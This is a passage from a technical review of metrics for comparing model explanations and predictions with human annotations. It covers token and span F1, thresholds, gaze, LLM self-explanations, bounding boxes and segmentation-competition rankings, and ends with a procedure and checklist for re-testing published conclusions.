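In the reading comprehension texts, people marked whole sentences. A model that selects sentences usually gets all of a sentence's words or none of them, which probably explains why its two scores are almost equal. A model that selects words can raise its token score by selecting part of a sentence, even if it doesn't match the span. With 4,848 test items, this reversal is probably larger than sampling error. The film review result is less certain because it depends on a token F1 gap of 0.037 over 200 reviews.

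Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, found similar reversals on film reviews and scientific abstracts. Their model, RTP, classifies a text and marks its evidence in the same step, and they designed it to mark long passages. Shapley sampling and occlusion explain an ordinary classifier by removing words.

| Method | Film reviews, token F1 | Film reviews, span F1 | Abstracts, token F1 | Abstracts, span F1 |
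|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on highlights | 0.514 | 0.144 | 0.406 | 0.231 |
| RTP | 0.466 | 0.203 | 0.362 | 0.226 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.390 | 0.082 | 0.301 | 0.084 |
| Occlusion | 0.367 | 0.151 | 0.277 | 0.145 |

Shapley sampling scores higher than occlusion on token F1 but lower on span F1 in both collections, although both methods explain the same classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß note that Shapley sampling gives high values to a few words scattered through the text, which suits a token score better than a span score. RTP overtakes the model trained on highlights, but only on film reviews. They attribute this to the test highlights being more extensive than the training highlights. The results have no confidence intervals, but the reversal between Shapley sampling and occlusion is more convincing than the RTP result because it occurs in both collections.

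The span scores in the two studies have almost the same name but are not comparable. Brinner and Zarrieß average the best IoU for each run, without requiring an IoU of 0.5, and repeat the calculation at 19 cuts. At a single cut, their rule would give the first two models in the worked example 0.23 and 0.57 instead of 0 and 1.00.

They also add token F1, span F1 and two deletion-test scores to get an overall score. On film reviews, Shapley sampling gets a higher overall score (1.328) than the model trained on highlights (1.295), even though the trained model leads on both agreement scores. The deletion tests have more influence on the total because they vary more, as the behavioural scores do in Brain-Score.

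### How many words to keep

Most explanation methods give every word a value, so researchers have to decide how many words to keep. Suppose a person marks 4 words in a 21-word text and a method picks words at random. The method's expected token F1 is 0.19 if it keeps 4 words, 0.24 if it keeps 7 and 0.32 if it keeps all 21. Keeping more words can therefore raise the score even when the words are chosen at random.

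*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) tested how the number of words kept affects the agreement between six explanation methods and people. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least three people had highlighted words in each test item. When every method kept the same small number of words, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed with people more than most gradient methods did. The gradient methods needed more words to reach similar agreement.

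The team then let the number of words kept vary, keeping a word if its value was above the sentence's average and higher than the values of both neighbouring words. With this rule, LIME, SHAP and plain gradients lost their advantage over the other methods. Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input benefited the most.

Part of the improvement may come from keeping more words. The rule kept an average of 7.3 words for integrated gradients and 4.5 for SHAP, while people marked about 4. When Kamp and colleagues measured agreement between methods, their rule did no better than keeping a fixed number of words when that number was above five. A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), warns that keeping too many words artificially raises agreement.

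Their agreement score also has an unusual scale. For each word that at least one method picked, it takes the share of methods that picked that word, then averages these shares. For two methods this equals (1 + IoU) / 2, so two methods with no words in common still score 0.5.

A comparison can also be uneven if the methods use different rules to decide how many words to select. *Learning to Explain* reports that its network has a higher token F1 than 13 other methods on all three of its datasets. For each test, the network learned from highlights for the other two tasks. People made the training highlights for one dataset, and a language model made them for the other two. On grammar judgements, the network scored 0.468 and the next best method 0.356. But the network keeps every word with a probability above 0.5, so the number of words can vary by text, while the other methods keep a fixed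 number. Testing all the methods with the same number of words would show how much of the network's lead comes from this difference.

### Highlights and reading gaze

Some studies use eye movements during reading as the reference. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gaze and highlights produce the same ranking of explanation methods. Participants looked for the answer to a question in an English, Spanish or German text while a webcam recorded their gaze. The team ranked five methods for each of four models in each language, once against gaze and once against the marked answer.

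The two rankings were significantly correlated in 9 of the 12 cases, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.97. A correlation of 0.52 would not be significant with five methods, so the test probably counted each model's three training runs separately. That would overstate the evidence, because the runs are not independent tests of the methods.

The main difference was that first-layer attention tended to rank higher when scored against gaze than against the marked answers, where gradient methods usually did better. This is plausible because people have to read much of a text to find the answer. The English texts averaged 97 tokens and the answers 2.6. Gaze separated answer words from other words with an AUC (0.5 is chance) of about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German.

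The choice between correlation and overlap can also affect how much agreement a study appears to find. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) compared gaze, highlights and integrated gradients on words that convey a text's style. It found some agreement about which words were above the median, but little correlation between the values. The IoU of all three sets of words was 0.05 to 0.06, which could be due to chance. If gaze and gradients each selected half the words and people highlighted a fifth, all independently, the expected IoU would be about 0.06.

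Studies are difficult to compare because they use different scores. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used KL divergence, while *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) used Spearman correlation. A review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), describes varied results from studies that also used different models, layers and measures of reading, so their disagreements can't be attributed to the score alone.

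Language models can put much of their attention on the first token whatever the sentence means, which can also distort agreement scores. Suppose two models each put 90% of their attention there and the remaining 10% on entirely different tokens. Their histogram intersection (SIM) is 0.90, but it falls to 0 if the first token is left out. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) removes this attention before measuring the divergence between models. A study that compares attention with gaze should state whether it does the same.

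### Words that a language model quotes

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) asked four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then list the words that supported their answers. Cohen's kappa between the models' words and human highlights was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews. It was 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles about forced labour and 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about climate change.

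Brandl and Eberle chose kappa because F1 depends on how much people highlight. If a person and a model each mark half the words at random, their expected F1 is about 0.5. If each marks a tenth, it is about 0.1. Kappa is about 0 in both cases. The climate annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57 on F1 averaged over the classes but 0.36 on kappa. Brandl and Eberle report the agreement between models and people only in kappa, so whether token F1 or span F1 would rank the four models differently is untested.

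Two other choices affect the scores. The prompt for film reviews set a maximum number of words, which acted as a threshold. The team also scored each model only on the texts it had classified correctly, so each model was scored on a different set. On one forced-labour category, Gemma 3 had a classification F1 of 0.25 and Mistral 0.57. A fairer ranking would use only the texts that all four models classified correctly.

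Researchers also have to find the quoted words in the text. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) matches each quotation to its first occurrence. If a review contains "good" twice and the person highlighted the second, a model that quotes "good" gets no credit, even if the quotation refers to the second one too.

A quotation is part of the model's output, so its agreement with a human highlight shows even less about what the model used than an evidence map's agreement does. A map is at least calculated from the model's internal values or its responses to changed inputs, whereas a model can produce a quotation by predicting which words a person would find convincing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that people also give convincing reasons for choices that experimenters have secretly altered. Herrewijnen,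 Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that convincing explanations from models can still help people make decisions, which is a separate question from whether they show what the model used.

Masking the quoted words gives more direct evidence. When Brandl and Eberle did this, the models' preference for the correct answer fell at least as sharply as when they masked words that people had highlighted. But they started with the words whose removal had the largest effect, and the drop was smaller when they masked words in random order. The test is evidence that the quotations include influential words, but it doesn't show that they include all of them.

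### Boxes and points

Multimodal language models can also give a box or a point in a picture as evidence, as with the radiographs discussed earlier. Three scores are common:

- **Mean IoU** averages the IoU between the model's box and the human box.
- **Accuracy at IoU 0.5** is the share of images on which that IoU is at least 0.5.
- **Point-in-box accuracy** is the share of images on which the model's point, or the centre of its box, lies inside the human box.

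Suppose three models each draw boxes on four images:

| Model | IoU on each image | Mean IoU | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 | Centre in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0 | **0.68** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | **1.00** |

Model B draws the tightest boxes but misses one object completely. Model C's boxes are perfectly centred but have 2.5 times the area of the human boxes, so every one fails at IoU 0.5 but passes the point test.

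The point test is more lenient because every box with an IoU above 0.5 passes it, but many boxes that pass have a lower IoU. If the centre of the model's box lies outside the human box, the human box can cover at most half of the model's box, so IoU cannot exceed 0.5.

### Correct clicks outside the box

Point-in-box scoring can also be too strict if the human box is too narrow. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose where to click, given a screenshot and an instruction. Benchmarks such as ScreenSpot-v2 accept only clicks inside one marked box. But a web page often has several elements that do the same thing, such as a product's picture and name, which both open the product page.

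The team built a code-hosting site and an online shop, carried out each model's clicks, and checked whether they had the same effect as clicking the marked element. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Code site, box | Code site, effect | Shop, box | Shop, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 92.3 |

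On the code site, about one in five of the clicks that box scoring rejected had the intended effect. In the shop, it was about one in three. Scoring by effect raised accuracy mostly on items with duplicated elements. On 193 code-site items where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing, accuracy was 28.5–35.2% when scored by box and 90.7–100% when scored by effect. Box scoring rarely accepted a click on a part of the box that does nothing.

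In the shop, GTA1-7B goes from 0.17 points behind Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.26 points ahead. These gaps are small enough that the result is a tie rather than a change in ranking.

Reviewers also judged a sample of rejected clicks by 11 models on ScreenSpot-v2 without knowing which model made them. They found that 14.4% of rejected clicks on web pages were correct, compared with about 1% on mobile and desktop screens. The share was 20.6% for clicks by the three strongest models and 2.9% for clicks made only by smaller ones, so the narrow boxes penalise strong models more.

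Correcting for this would raise accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. That is enough to matter, because the median gap between a new model and the best earlier model of its size is 1.15 points in the papers Yuan and colleagues reviewed. The gap between GTA1-7B and UI-Venus-1.5-8B would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.7. Three pairs of models would change order, but the correction is too uncertain to tell which model in each pair is better.

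Human highlights can be too narrow in the same way. A film review may contain several sentences that each show it is positive, and an annotator may mark only one. A model that quotes a different one gets a token F1 of 0, although its evidence is just as good. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the supporting evidence in some of their test texts.

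## How to test whether a published conclusion survives another metric

Anyone who has a study's evidence maps and human references can test whether its conclusion holds under other metrics. The test is fair only if those metrics measure the kind of agreement the conclusion is about and the tester chooses them before seeing the results.

### The procedure

1. **Write the conclusion as a level, a ranking or a trend.** For example, "The model's inside share is higher than that of a centred region" is a level, and "Model A has a higher inside share than Model B" is a ranking.
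2. **List the references, thresholds, scores and controls that answer the same question.** For the claim that a model relies on the lesion and little else, precision, the inside share and the hit rate qualify, but recall and IoU don't. Keep only one of any pair of scores that are mathematically related, such as Dice and IoU. Reinke and colleagues found three competitions that had unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same metric.
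3. **Name the main score before looking at results.** It should be the score that fits the claim best, which may not be the one the study used.
4. **Recompute the scores from the released maps.** If a study released only the number of shared, map-only and reference-only pixels in each image, that is enough for IoU, Dice, precision and recall. The inside share, hit rate and distances need the maps themselves.
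5. **Add a chance control and a human ceiling.** Calculate both separately for each score.
6. **Resample images, not boxes or pixels.** Draw images at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Compute the difference between two models on that sample, and repeat about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. For a trend across models, resample the models too.
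7. **Count the flips that exceed sampling error.** A ranking of two models flips if the intervals for the main score and another score both exclude zero and lie on opposite sides of it. If either interval includes zero, the comparison is inconclusive.

Step 6 matters because pixels or boxes from the same image are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Images from the same patient are not independent either, so researchers who have several per patient should resample patients. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured the effect on 2,231 video frames from ten operations. When they resampled whole videos and then frames within them, the intervals for Dice were typically 2.3 times as wide as when they resampled frames alone. For one score on a task that involved recognising surgical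 actions, the intervals were 13.3 times as wide.

### A worked example

Suppose a study of 200 images, each from a different patient, concludes that three models rank A, B, C in how much they rely on skin lesions rather than the surrounding skin. The lesion covers 8% of the image on average. The main score is the inside share, and the alternatives are the hit rate and the precision of the strongest 5% and 20% of pixels.

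| Score | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside share | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| Hit rate | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | A, C, B |
| Precision, top 5% | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.49 | A, C, B |
| Precision, top 20% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | B, A, C |

Kendall's tau between two rankings is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three models form three pairs. The hit rate reverses one of them, B and C, so its tau with the inside share is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The other two alternatives also reverse one pair each, so their tau is the same.

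Resampling the images shows that these three reversals are not equally important:

| Score | A minus B (95% interval) | B minus C (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside share | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Hit rate | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |
| Precision, top 5% | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.18) | −0.08 (−0.12 to −0.04) |
| Precision, top 20% | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |

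Only the reversal of B and C on top-5% precision is a flip. B and C are too close to separate on the hit rate, as are A and B on top-20% precision, although B scores nominally higher than A there.

The flip changes the ranking but not which model comes first. "A relies on the lesion more than C" holds, assuming A's lead over C exceeds sampling error on all four scores. "A relies on the lesion more than B" holds on three scores and is inconclusive on the fourth. Whether "B relies on the lesion more than C" holds depends on whether the claim is about all the evidence or only the strongest. Readers could not learn any of this from tau alone, so a report should also list the pairs that changed order.

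A table of published averages sometimes allows a rough version of this test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, scored six map methods on two convolutional networks and eight sets of images. The method with the highest IoU differed from the one with the highest hit rate in 9 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset. One of the nine was a test in which a network classified people in photographs as men or women:

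| Map method | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | **0.344** | 0.214 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the image | 0.342 | **0.331** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 |

Integrated gradients and RISE are nearly tied on IoU, so the change of winner does not count as a reversal. But integrated gradients is far ahead of Grad-CAM on IoU and clearly behind it on hit rate. The test set should contain about 520 annotated images. Even if the two methods never scored a hit on the same image, the gap in hit rate would be about three standard errors, and the gap in IoU is larger still. This reversal is therefore real, but checking whether it depends on the IoU threshold would require the maps.

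### Pooling pixels, averaging images and averaging classes

Researchers can also change a ranking by combining the same scores differently. Suppose 90 X-rays show an enlarged heart and 10 show a lung nodule. The combined area of the model's region and the reference region is 1,000 pixels for each heart and 20 for each nodule. Model A has an IoU of 0.70 on every heart and 0.20 on every nodule, while Model B has an IoU of 0.60 on every image.

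| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the pixels from all images, then compute IoU | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Average over images | **0.65** | 0.60 |
| Average within each finding, then over the two findings | 0.45 | **0.60** |

Pooling gives the nodules almost no weight because they contain so few pixels. Averaging over images gives them a tenth of the weight, and averaging by class gives them half. An average over images suits a claim about the typical X-ray in this collection, while an average by class suits a claim that the model finds disease of any kind. With the class average, however, half of the score would depend on only ten nodule images.

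Pooling pixels across images rarely suits a claim about agreement with people. In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) also recommend scoring each image first rather than pooling, because pixels in the same image are highly correlated. Practice still varies. *NucEval* (2026) reports that the PUMA competition averaged scores over images when entrants outlined cell nuclei but pooled all the images when they outlined tissue.

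Borst, Horn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real predictions in *MedSegBenchmarker*. They compared up to 11 segmentation models on three medical datasets at two image resolutions, and combined the same pixel counts in all three ways. The top-ranked model changed in three of the six settings, and in each case averaging over images gave a different result from the other two methods.

Pooling and averaging by class always gave the same winner, although they ranked up to seven models differently. They had to agree on one of the datasets, because it has only a single class to outline and the two methods are identical there. The rank correlations between methods were never below 0.93, even where the winner changed, so a high rank correlation is weak evidence that a claim about the best model will hold. Some of the changes may be between near ties, because ranks do not measure the gaps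 between models.

### Rankings in segmentation competitions

Competitions provide the largest re-tests of this kind. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, collected the results of medical segmentation competitions held in 2015 and re-ranked the entrants in 56 tasks. They changed one choice at a time:

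- **Metric.** In one task, the algorithm that came tenth and last on the Hausdorff distance came first on HD95, its 95th-percentile version.
- **Aggregation.** Organisers can average each algorithm's scores and then rank the averages, or rank the algorithms on each image and then average the ranks. They can also use the median instead of the mean. In some tasks, such changes moved almost every team to a different place.
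- **Annotator.** The team made 13 comparisons between pairs of people who had outlined the same images. Switching from one person's outlines to the other's changed the ranking in 15% of comparisons on Dice, 46% on the Hausdorff distance and 62% on HD95.
- **Test images.** When the team resampled the images, the winner on Dice was stable in only 21% of tasks. In some tasks, leaving out a single image was enough to change the winner.

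Competition tasks typically had only about 20 test cases, so many winners probably had no lead beyond sampling error. When the winner changes under another metric, the original conclusion has therefore often lost support rather than been reversed. *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), the preprint of the study, also shows that leaving out results can change the winner. Of 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first on mean Dice if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results.

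Small leads are still common. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 221 segmentation papers from a leading conference in 2023. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 10% tested whether the difference was statistically significant. A typical lead was 0.01 in Dice, and a typical test set had 62 images. In 53% of the papers, the team estimated a more than 5% chance that the top method was not really better than the runner-up. Confirming a lead of 0.01 would take about ten times as many images.

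These probabilities are approximate. They depend on how strongly two models' scores correlate across images, which papers rarely report, so the team estimated it from other data. Still, anyone re-testing a conclusion should first check whether the original result exceeds sampling error. If it doesn't, the conclusion lacks support even under the original metric.

Some competitions now routinely report such checks. *FUGC* (2026) describes a competition on outlining the cervix, whose organisers ranked entrants in five ways on each metric, drew 1,000 resamples and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

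### Conflicting rankings of explanation methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found similar conflicts among scores for evidence maps. It compared 17 methods for making these maps on photographs, medical images and 3D data. Its 20 scores measured faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input (robustness) and conciseness (complexity).

Even scores meant to measure the same property gave conflicting rankings. On 2D images, raw attention ranked first of the 17 methods on one faithfulness score, infidelity, and last on another, which removes parts of the image step by step. For four methods, including occlusion and Score-CAM, only about 27% of cases showed significantly more agreement among the scores on the method's rank than random rankings would produce.

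Klein and colleagues' results show that scores with the same label, such as "faithfulness", aren't necessarily interchangeable, and the same caution applies to scores labelled "alignment". Klein and colleagues left out scores that compare maps with human references because these require annotated images, so their results don't show how often IoU and the hit rate disagree.

They recommend ranking the methods on each score separately, then reporting each method's average rank and its standard deviation across scores. The standard deviation shows disagreement that the average would hide. But ranks discard the size of each gap, and an average rank still combines scores that may measure different things. For a claim about agreement with people, a table with one row per score is easier to interpret.

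Tomsett and colleagues suggest checking whether a score ranks the methods consistently across images. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings look random. A low alpha means the ranking on any one image is unreliable, even though an average over many images may be reliable. Researchers should then avoid supporting a general claim with a few example maps.

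### Choosing scores from the properties of the problem

*Metrics Reloaded* offers a systematic way to choose scores, which its 73 authors and advisers developed through several rounds of surveys and workshops. The user first describes the problem in a "fingerprint", a list of properties such as object size and annotation quality. The user then follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of scores, with guidance on how to apply them. For segmentation, the result is usually one overlap score and one boundary score, since the two have different weaknesses.

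Most of the questions also make sense for evidence maps, but some of the answers change:

| Question in the fingerprint | Advice for segmentation | Use with evidence maps |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worse to mark too much or too little? | Use Fβ if one error is worse | Use precision or the inside share if reliance on the background is the concern, and recall if missed evidence is |
| Are the objects small compared with the pixels? | Avoid overlap scores if the annotations may also be noisy | Compare the objects with the map's cells, which can be much larger than pixels |
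| Are the annotations imprecise? | Use a boundary score with a tolerance | Report a human ceiling, and allow for errors smaller than a map cell |
| Can the output be empty? | Plan how to score empty outputs | Do the same for every hard score |
| Do the images come in groups, such as several per patient? | Take the groups into account when averaging | Do the same, and resample the groups |
| Do exact boundaries matter? | Give boundary scores more weight | Usually leave them out |

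Another useful general rule from the framework is that the metric should suit the problem rather than the design of the algorithm. For evidence maps, this means choosing a score that fits the claim rather than the shape of the maps.

But with evidence maps, researchers have to separately answer questions that don't arise in segmentation, such as what the human reference records, whether part of the object is enough to give the right answer, and whether the map is faithful to the model.

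The recommendations come from expert consensus rather than experiments. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another. They required more than 75% agreement on each part of the framework, and disagreement never exceeded 7%. This is good evidence of what specialists in biomedical imaging consider sound practice, but few of them were considering evidence maps.

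### Two objections

If any metric is allowed, trying enough of them will always reverse some result. Recall, for example, can reverse almost any ranking based on precision, because it rewards marking the entire image. Excluding metrics that don't measure what the original conclusion was about removes reversals of this kind.

Chance can also produce reversals. The worked example compares three pairs of models on three alternative scores, which makes nine comparisons. If the models were really equal, each 95% interval would have a 2.5% chance of lying entirely on the wrong side of zero. With nine independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result would be about 20%. Using 99.4% intervals would reduce that chance to below 5%. The interval for B minus C on top-5% precision would then run from about −0.14 to −0.02, so the reversal would remain.

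A flip that passes both checks shows that the original conclusion was too broad, not that it was worthless. In the example, more of B's total evidence lies on the lesion than C's, but C's strongest evidence lies there more often than B's. Each of these statements is more useful than "B is more aligned than C".

The other objection to reporting many scores is that a company could calculate twelve and advertise only the three on which its model wins. But reporting a single score doesn't prevent this, because readers can't tell whether the researchers tried eleven others first. Selective quotation is easy to spot when researchers name the main score in advance and publish the whole table. For similar reasons, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend that organisers publish the full design of a competition before it begins.

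Naming a score in advance is harder in a re-test because the original results are already public. The researcher may also have an incentive to find a reversal, which is more interesting than a confirmation. Researchers can limit this problem by publishing the list of scores before computing any of them, or by having someone who hasn't seen the results choose the scores. The list should also include scores likely to support the original conclusion, provided they answer the same question.

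### Reporting checklist

- The conclusion, written as a level, ranking or trend, and the question it answers
- The map method, the class it explains and the resolution of the maps
- The kind of human reference, who made it and what instructions they had
- The main score, and when the researchers chose it
- Every other score they calculated, and the reason for each one they excluded
- The threshold rule, with results across a range of thresholds for hard scores
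- The chance control and the human ceiling, as raw scores
- The number of images, and how the researchers treated empty maps and missing results
- Whether the average is over images, patients or classes
- Confidence intervals for differences between models, and the unit that the researchers resampled
- Each pair of models that changed order, marked as a flip or as inconclusive
- The maps, references and scores for each image, or at least the pixel counts
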